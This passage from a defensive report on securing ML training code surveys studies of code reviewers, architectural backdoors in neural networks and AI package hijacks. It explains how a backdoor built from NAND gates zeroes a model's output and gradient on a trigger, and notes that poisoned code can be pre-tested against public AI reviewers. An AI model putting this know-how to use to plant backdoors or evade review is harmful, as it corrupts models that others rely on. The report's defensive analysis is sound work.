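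Two more groups had a security checklist as well as the instruction, and one group's checklist was tailored to this change. Neither group found significantly more flaws than the people who had only the instruction. When people without the instruction explained why they had missed a flaw, many said they were looking at something else, such as the code's structure, or didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. One expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with such issues.

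Reviewers also do better with flaws they have seen before. An earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), gave 146 reviewers one of two versions of a change to a program that manages staff holidays. One version allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. This is a standard textbook example, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The other version accepted negative numbers where they would benefit the user. Only 14 of 66 reviewers found that flaw, although both flaws come from trusting the user's input.

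The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number, but 60 of the 146 never found their flaw. A hidden loss term is more like the unchecked number than the SQL injection, because few reviewers will have seen an example of one.

The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, while a library's maintainers know their own code much better. However, nobody had tried to disguise the flaws in either experiment.

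### Backdoors in the model's structure

Two smaller studies used architectural backdoors, which were deliberately hidden in the code that defines a model's layers and connections. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch.

The first of the two studies is *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), in which Langford, Shumailov and colleagues build the trigger detector from ordinary arithmetic with no adjustable weights. For two inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, the expression

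sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers call this a NAND gate, and combinations of NAND gates can express any logical condition. An attacker can therefore build a detector d(x) that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't. One version of the backdoor then replaces the model's output f(x) with

f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

The backdoored code gives the normal output on ordinary inputs. When the trigger is present, the output is all zeros regardless of the weights. The gradient is also zero, so further training can't remove the backdoor. Across twelve designs, the median backdoor took nine extra lines of code.

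Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models from the same random seed and got weights that matched bit for bit. An auditor who recomputed the training with clean code and compared the weights would therefore find no difference. The backdoor exists only in the code and the graph of operations that the code produces, so reading either is the most direct way to find it.

The reviewers were eleven students and researchers from a university computer science department. In the first part of the study, they had a minute to compare each pair of model definitions and say which they preferred. They chose the backdoored definition in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one. They gave simplicity, style and familiarity as their reasons. The few who pointed to part of a backdoor soon dismissed it.

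In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do, warned participants that some of the models might have one, and gave them two minutes per model. The paper reports that participants found 10 backdoors in 55 reviews, but 25 of those reviews were of clean models. Its model-by-model counts add up to 11 backdoors found in 30 reviews of backdoored models, or 37%. Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct finds. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models.

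How often reviewers found the backdoor depended heavily on the model. Four of six found it in one model and four of five in another, but only one of eight found it in a third. One backdoor replaced some instances of the variable name x with Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look almost the same. Only one of six reviewers identified it, even though the code editor showed a warning about unusual characters. When reviewers suspected the wrong code, it was most often a standard passage that downloads pretrained weights.

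In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 14 practitioners, mostly doctoral students, and gave them more time. They used two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Their backdoor adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values when a chosen word or character appears, which pushes the answer in the attacker's direction. The backdoor code made up 1% to 1.5% of the file and matched the style of the code around it.

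The 14 participants had 15 minutes to choose between a clean and a backdoored file for each model. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file, partly because the extra code looked like an added feature. Nobody raised a security concern. Participants then received a warning, a description of the backdoor and five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

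The table combines the four experiments. In the 2022 study by Braz and colleagues, the two columns show results from different people, but in the other three, the same people reviewed code first without a warning and then with one.

| Hidden flaw | Found without a warning | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in an error message | 3% | 46% |
| Weak password protection | 21% | 61% |
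| SQL injection | 65% | 81% in total |
| Unchecked number | 21% | 32% in total |
| Backdoors in six image models | None reported | 37% |
| Backdoor in Qwen3-VL | 0 of 14 people | 1 of 14 |
| Backdoor in BLIP | 0 of 14 people | 0 of 14 |

Both backdoor studies are too small to give reliable rates, as their papers acknowledge. Participants read whole files, whereas reviewers of a proposed change would see the added lines in a diff and could question the author, which should make the backdoors easier to find. But participants also had an advantage over real reviewers, because they received the right files and, in the second part, a description of what to look for.

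### The Linux experiment

*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, by Wu and Lu, studies "hypocrite commits", changes that seem helpful but introduce a serious flaw. Wu and Lu tested the idea on the maintainers of the Linux kernel, which led to a scandal. According to *Linux kernel team rejects University of Minnesota researchers’ apology* (l33tdawg, 2021), a repost from Ars Technica, the researchers found three minor bugs and fixed each in a way that completed a vulnerability already partly present in the code. A reviewer would therefore see a correct fix, while the vulnerability depended on lines outside the diff. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports five changes in total, sent from two accounts under false identities.

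Criticism began in late 2020, when one of the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020) apologised for a misleading abstract and said the goal was to make the handling of such changes more secure. Other researchers complained to the organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper. They objected that the study experimented on people, the kernel's developers, with no indication that an ethics board had approved it beforehand.

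In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, announced that the Linux kernel project would reject changes from the University of Minnesota by default. The researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), explaining that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper, writing that they had studied the community without appropriate consent and approval. Kernel developers had to recheck 435 earlier contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

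TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's advisory board found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel. This doesn't show that reviewers noticed the flaws, because a change can fail to get in for other reasons. Five attempts are also too few to measure how often reviewers miss flaws. Even if all five had contained a flaw and reviewers had caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

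The researchers' excuse has some basis, since a warning changes how people review, as the experiments by Braz and colleagues confirm. But maintainers could still consent in advance to receiving test changes at some unannounced point in the following year, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. In *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the advisory board recommended writing a best-practices document with researchers.

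### Passing tests and the reviewer's trust

Reviewers usually know whether a change has passed its tests, and a pass could make them read it less carefully. The closest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who collected 76,105 pull requests from deep-learning projects with unit tests. About a quarter of these changed a test file. Maintainers merged 82.8% of those and 74.4% of the rest.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.113, but that is the ratio of the two acceptance rates. The odds of acceptance were about 4.8 to 1 for requests with tests and 2.9 to 1 for those without, so the odds ratio is about 1.66. With this many requests, the association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

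The higher acceptance rate for changes with tests doesn't show that tests make reviewers less careful. Experienced contributors are more likely to write tests, and their code is probably better to begin with. Writing a test also helps an author find mistakes before review, and some maintainers refuse a new feature until it has a test. Each of these would raise the acceptance rate even if reviewers read every line with equal care. Acceptance times also offer little evidence that reviewers relax, since changes with tests took 6.25 days on average and those without took 6.43.

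The figures also compare changes that include tests with changes that don't, regardless of whether the tests passed. To find out whether passing tests make reviewers careless, a researcher would have to plant the same flaw in the same change and show the test results to only half of the reviewers. Braz and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2022, but they told all participants to assume that the tests passed, so they had no comparison group.

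The reason for the association hardly matters to an attacker. If changes with tests are more likely to be accepted, the attacker can write tests that the poisoned code passes.

### More code and fewer human readers

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

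The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many requests received no human review. The share of requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without comment. Automated review by AI rose from about 19% of requests to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that the reversal rate misses many defects. It is even weaker evidence about backdoors, because developers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it. The company sells business software and had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so a volunteer-run library's experience may differ. But its maintainers can also receive AI-written changes from anyone, and a poisoned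 change is easier to miss in a long queue.

Automated reviewers can make up for the lost human attention only if they are good at detecting deliberate deception. These reviewers are "only beginning to be evaluated", according to He and colleagues. Langford and colleagues tried two chatbots on their six backdoored models in January 2024. GPT-3.5 found essentially nothing, though it mentioned the lookalike letters as a possible typing error. Google's Bard identified the backdoor in half of the models when asked whether anything looked suspicious. A longer prompt that defined such a backdoor and gave an example didn't improve Bard's results.

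According to the paper, Bard generally did better than the human reviewers. But the test included no clean models, and Bard often flagged harmless parts, so a fair comparison would need its false-alarm rate. Both chatbots are also nearly three years old, and today's models are far better at reading code, so the results are weak evidence of what a current AI reviewer would catch.

One practical advantage of AI reviewers is that they don't get tired, so a project can instruct them to check every change for a second use of the model or for changed labels. As with the tests, however, an attacker can test the poisoned code on a publicly available reviewer in private before submitting it.

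### Practices for reviewing training code

The best-supported practice is to tell reviewers what to look for. Braz and colleagues assigned people to groups and found that a short instruction had a large effect, while the longer checklists added nothing measurable. For a change to training code, the instruction could be to check whether the loss uses any inputs or labels that the user didn't supply. The backdoor studies suggest that this practice has limits, since the warning helped only one of the 14 reviewers in Briglia and colleagues' study. Reviewers may need to see an example before an instruction helps them.

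Langford and colleagues offer a way to narrow the search in model definitions. A trigger detector needs data in which the attacker can recognise the trigger without knowing the weights, such as the raw input or the final output. Only a few places in a typical model handle such data, so a reviewer can concentrate on those. They caution against relying on a diagram of the model, because torchviz, a common tool, shows only the parts that have weights and so omits most of these backdoors.

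The evidence for a second reviewer is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which more reviews or reviewers were associated with better security, but also a contradictory study of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. If two people each had a 21% chance of finding a flaw and worked independently, at least one of them would find it 38% of the time. But reviewers tend to miss the same things. Fourteen people looked at the BLIP backdoor, and a fifteenth would probably not have helped much. A second approval also does not help if the attacker has stolen the account that gives it.

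Projects can name owners for the loss and optimiser code, so that every change to it needs a specialist's approval. None of these experiments tested this arrangement. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often found more flaws, which is a reason to choose regular reviewers as owners. Formal responsibility seems to matter less, so an owner who understands the mathematics is probably more useful than one who only has the title. In the 2022 experiment, people whose job included looking for vulnerabilities found the weak password protection more often, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for experience and other factors.

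Projects could also require contributors to state the numerical effect of each training change, for example that the loss on a fixed batch stays the same to six digits, or that it rises by 2% for a stated reason. The reviewer could then check a number instead of judging the author's intentions. The five-decimal agreement reported after the gradient-accumulation fix in Transformers is an example. The experiments on reviewers don't cover this practice either, and like any value test, it misses a hidden term that is inactive on the chosen batch. Also requiring figures from late in a training run would make this gap harder to exploit.

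The remaining proposal is to have someone other than the author write the tests. An author may choose, deliberately or by accident, only inputs on which faulty code gives the right answer. A second person could work from the published formula, without looking at the new code, and choose inputs the author doesn't know about. None of the studies of reviewers compared tests written by the author with tests written by someone else, so the case for the proposal rests on known failures such as the gradient-accumulation tests.

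## Signatures, provenance records and reproducible builds

Reviewers approve source code, but most users install a finished package that somebody built from it. An attacker who can't get poisoned code past a reviewer can try to add it later, between the repository and the user's machine. A typical Python library gets there in five steps:

1. A maintainer merges a change into the public repository, which creates a new commit, a snapshot of all the source files.
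2. The maintainer chooses a commit to release and marks it with a tag, such as v2.4.0.
3. A build server fetches that commit and packs it into a wheel, Python's format for packages that are ready to install. It often makes a source archive too.
4. The server uploads the files to PyPI, the Python Package Index, where most people get their Python packages.
5. The user's installer, usually pip, downloads the wheel and unpacks it.

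Hashes, signatures, provenance records and reproducible builds each protect some of these steps. None of them shows that the source code is harmless.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest safeguard is hash pinning, which means recording the hash of every package a project uses. PyPI publishes a hash for each file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. In its hash-checking mode, pip refuses any file whose hash isn't on the project's list, so a malicious new version can't replace the recorded one. But if the recorded file was already malicious, pip will install it on every machine.

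A digital signature adds information about who released the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This works only if users know which public key to expect and publishers keep the private key safe for years. Many didn't manage this, and in 2023 PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures, the traditional kind, partly because users couldn't verify a large share of them.

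Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer proves control of an identity, such as an email address or a GitHub workflow (an automated job that GitHub runs for a project). Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and expires after ten minutes. The signer signs the file and throws the key away, and the signature goes into a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. An attacker has no stored key to steal, and publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. But the signature shows only that the signer controlled the identity at that moment, so an attacker who has taken over the workflow can still produce a valid one.

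The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has extended signing to trained models. Its model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in 2025, hashes every file of a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user can then detect any change to the weights after signing. But if poisoned training code put a backdoor in the weights before they were signed, the signature is still valid.

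### Provenance attestations and build levels

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. A project registers one of its GitHub workflows with PyPI, and when the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that proves its identity. PyPI exchanges the token for an upload password that expires after 15 minutes, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent PyPI password, which attackers often steal.

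Since November 2024, PyPI has also accepted provenance attestations, which are signed statements that link a file's hash to the repository and workflow that published it. PyPI checks each attestation and displays it beside the file. But it still accepts files without one, and users who want to reject such files generally need a separate tool.

A false attestation is worse than none, so it matters how hard the record is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades build systems by this:

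| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Honest mistakes, such as building the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Builds can't affect one another, and build scripts can't reach the signing key | Most tampering during the build |

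SLSA's highest build level, level 3, covers only the build, so a service that meets it can receive poisoned source code, build it correctly and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA later added separate levels for source control, the highest of which requires two people to agree to each change.

### Reproducible builds

A user who relies on an attestation has to trust the build server. With a reproducible build, other people can check the server's output by building the same source in the same specified environment and comparing the result with the published file. If every bit matches, nobody added anything during the build or the upload, unless the same tampering affected both builds.

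Most software doesn't build reproducibly without some effort, because builds often record the current time, the name of a temporary folder, or files in whatever order the disk returned them. Google's OSS Rebuild, which started in 2025, works around this for packages on PyPI and two other indexes without requiring anything from the original developers. It determines how to build a package from its public source, rebuilds it, removes harmless differences such as timestamps from both the rebuilt and published copies, and compares what remains. Google then publishes a signed record of the packages that match.

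Rebuilding is much easier for Transformers than for PyTorch. Transformers is written in Python, so its wheel holds mostly the same files as the repository. PyTorch's wheels contain large amounts of code compiled for particular processors, and the exact bytes depend on the compilers and settings. PyTorch also distributes many builds from its own index, where PyPI's attestations don't apply. On PyPI, a project can attest one release and not the next, so users of either library have to check the page for the file they are installing. People who install a library straight from its GitHub repository to get the newest features bypass the index's records.

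Suppose a maintainer merges a loss function with a hidden term. After the build, every user gets the same file with the same hash. The signature is valid, the attestation lists the right repository, and an independent rebuild matches bit for bit. All four safeguards work as designed without detecting the poisoned code.

The safeguards make the attacker's job harder, because the poisoned code has to appear in the public source, where a reviewer may find it. If someone does, provenance records help establish which releases contain it.

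### How attackers have hijacked packages

Attackers have hijacked several AI packages, and these incidents show which steps fail in practice. The table's last column is a judgement about safeguards that existed, or could have existed, at the time.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | How long the release was available | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Uploaded a package with the same name as a dependency | 5 days | Hash pinning, or reserving the name on PyPI |
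| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Planted code in a build cache, then used an old PyPI token | About 12 hours for the first release | Isolated builds; deleting the old token |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stole a PyPI token | About 40 minutes | Trusted publishing, with no stored token |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stole GitHub tokens and redirected the release pipeline | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Revoking a leaked key; rebuilding from public source before installation |
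| Microsoft agent-framework, November 2026 | Not known | 45 to 55 minutes | Hash pinning; checking for a matching tag |

PyTorch's nightly builds, the daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton that was hosted only on PyTorch's own index. An attacker, without having to break into PyTorch's systems, uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Pip searched both indexes and installed the attacker's package, which collected SSH keys and other files from users' machines. A check that required PyTorch's own signature would have rejected the package, but a check that accepted any valid signature would not, because the attacker could have signed it too.

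Ultralytics publishes widely used software for training object-detection models. An attacker opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained shell commands, and one of the project's workflows ran them. This let the attacker put malicious files into a cache that the release build later used. SLSA's third build level rules out this kind of interference between builds. The project already used trusted publishing, and its real workflow uploaded the malicious releases, so an attestation would have looked normal. Two days later the attacker published two more versions with an unrevoked PyPI token, probably left over from before the project switched to trusted publishing.

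### LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is a package that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models in one format. Attackers hijacked it twice in 2026. The second attack is more instructive because the project had already adopted several of the safeguards described above.

On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The attacker had obtained a PyPI token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that no malicious code reached the main branch, and that users of the project's Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the program with everything it needs) were safe because the image pinned its dependencies. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats the case as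 an example of a package that didn't match its source code.

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) explains that LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. In October, the attacker got past all these measures without forging anything.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that somebody at LiteLLM committed to a public repository on 27 May with a master key in it. The company noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter a system that ran coding agents, and found a GitHub token there that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used that token to run workflows that stole the tokens of two engineers.

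The attacker first tried to get a change to the release repository approved through the normal process, but failed because few people were allowed to approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how the change made the pipeline fetch its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm.

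A release still needed one person to start it and another to approve it. The approval normally had to come from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

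Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20. Park cites about 49,000 downloads, but these include automatic copies by mirrors and build systems, so probably far fewer machines were infected.

LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Trusted publishing did not block the upload because it came from the registered workflow, and Cosign signing did not help because the pipeline signed whatever it built. In November, LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, which protects against key theft but would have made no difference in October.

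An attestation would probably not have helped much. PyPI's attestations identify the workflow that published a file, and LiteLLM's real workflow published this one. A fuller provenance record might have listed the lookalike repository as an input, but someone would still have had to notice the extra hyphen or write a rule that allowed only the correct address.

Comparing the LiteLLM 1.107.0 release with its public source would have exposed the attack. Singh (2026) made this comparison on the day of the attack in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The wheels contained three files that appeared in no public commit. The source archive lacked those files, and its only sign of the attack was one added line in a configuration file, which set the build tool to include a folder called "cook".

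Singh's comparison also shows why such checks are hard to automate. The tag v1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose configuration gave the version as 1.108.0. The source archive matched a different commit, made almost two hours later, except for five edited files. Four of those edits were harmless and also occurred in earlier, legitimate releases. A tool that flagged every mismatch would have flagged LiteLLM's clean releases too, and users would soon have learned to ignore it.

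### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, the first at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:20 according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, or by 21:30 according to Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026).

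Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know how the attacker got in. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted five days later that the company hadn't explained it. The attacker published the second bad version after the clean release had replaced the first, so removing one bad release evidently didn't end the attacker's access.

Read's evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded the release directly to PyPI. The repository had no tag for version 1.26.1, its main branch didn't contain the malicious code, and the attacker uploaded only a wheel, whereas Microsoft's releases also include a source archive. A quick check for a matching tag in the repository would have been enough to catch this release, but not the October LiteLLM release, which had one.

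Users who had pinned version 1.26.0 were safe. Those with a loose requirement, such as "1.26 or later", could get the malicious version automatically. The package is usually downloaded about 41,000 times a week, or roughly 180 times in 45 minutes. Read found that the attacker's collection address had captured at most 50 requests.

### What the payloads did

None of the reports on these incidents describes a change to how models train. The PyTorch, LiteLLM and agent-framework payloads stole credentials and other private data. The Ultralytics attacker controlled the training code of a popular vision library for about half a day, but used the compromised releases to mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

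The October LiteLLM release could run new code from the attacker as well as steal credentials. *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a background program that checked a web address every hour and ran whatever Python code the attacker supplied. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), also lists remote code loading. The attacker could have used this to alter an installed training library, though no report describes this happening.

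The malicious LiteLLM and agent-framework packages could have affected model training, even though neither library trains models. Both packages installed a small .pth file, which Python runs every time it starts in that environment, even if the program never uses the package. A training program in the same environment would have run the attacker's code first. Such code could replace PyTorch's loss function in memory without changing PyTorch's files on disk, so their hashes would still match. This follows from how Python works, and there is no sign that either attacker tried it.

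All five hijacks were discovered within days, most within hours. A user who waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided all of them. But waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. Credential theft and mining are much easier to notice than poisoned training code, which could easily go unreported for more than a week.

Some attackers already hide malicious code from initial checks. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign in which a working mail-reading package carried an encrypted payload. The key was the name of a module that Python loads with requests, a very common library. The payload ran in real projects that already used requests, but it stayed encrypted when a scanner tested the package alone, because the module was never loaded. The code that decrypted the payload was in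 a second package from a different account, so neither package looked dangerous by itself. The researchers who found the campaign say that such a package can pass functional testing. Attestations wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because they would have correctly named the attacker's own accounts.

### The xz archive

Reproducible builds compare a package with its source, so somebody has to decide what counts as the source. The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program that almost every Linux system includes, exploited this. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work for the project, became a maintainer, and gained the right to publish releases.

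Linux distributions built xz from an archive that the maintainer prepared, not directly from the public repository. The two normally differ a little, because release archives include build scripts that a tool generates. In versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, Jia Tan put an altered build script in the archive but not in the repository. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. During the build, the altered script extracted code from these files and inserted it into the xz library.

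On some systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads this library. The backdoor let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on those systems without logging in. The script inserted the backdoor only when it detected a package build for certain kinds of Linux, so many ordinary test builds produced a clean library.

The backdoored releases had been available for about five weeks when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should have. By then, the releases had reached the test versions of several Linux distributions but few systems in ordinary use.

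The signatures on the archives were valid because Jia Tan was a real maintainer. Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Rebuilding from the repository would have produced a clean library, since the files there did nothing without the script, and the mismatch would have been a warning. But Jia Tan could also have committed the script to the repository and hoped that nobody read it closely, in which case the two builds would have matched.

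### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Even an exact match between source and package depends on the tools that made the package. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run, and it is a program itself, which an earlier version of the compiler usually translated. Thompson described an attack in three stages:

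1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, then restores the original, clean source.

The source of both the login program and the compiler is now harmless, so a reviewer who reads every line will find nothing. But each compiler still passes the trick on to the next one and inserts the secret password into every login program it compiles. Rebuilding doesn't help if everybody uses the same compiler, because they all get the same result.

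David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs a second compiler that somebody else wrote. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T the second compiler, and write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A should be the result of compiling its own source, so A = A(s). The test has three steps:

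1. Compile the source with the second compiler, which gives B = T(s).
2. Compile the source again with that result, which gives C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A won't match, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if A hasn't been tampered with, A and B both carry out the instructions in s, so they should translate any source in the same way. When they compile s itself, they should produce identical files, and C should equal A.

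If A contains Thompson's trick, it has extra code that isn't in s. The second compiler, T, would not normally add that code to B, so B doesn't add it to C, and the comparison fails. T can have backdoors of its own, as long as none of them recognises s and inserts the same code. Such a backdoor is very unlikely if T's developers had no connection with the attacker. Wheeler applied the test successfully to GCC, a major open-source compiler. He also showed that it detected a corrupted version of a small Lisp compiler, taken from Wolfgang Goerigk's earlier research on attacks like Thompson's.

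The test requires the compiler to give the same output every time, and a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the output. As with any reproducible build, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source. For instance, Clifford and colleagues' backdoor in the TVM compiler could pass the test if the attacker had added it to the public source.

Outsiders also can't use diverse double-compiling on a compiler whose source is secret. PyTorch's code for Nvidia's graphics processors goes through Nvidia's compiler, which is largely proprietary, so outsiders can't recompile that compiler and compare the results. They can instead run the same training step on a different kind of processor, with code from a different compiler, and check that the results agree within a tolerance.
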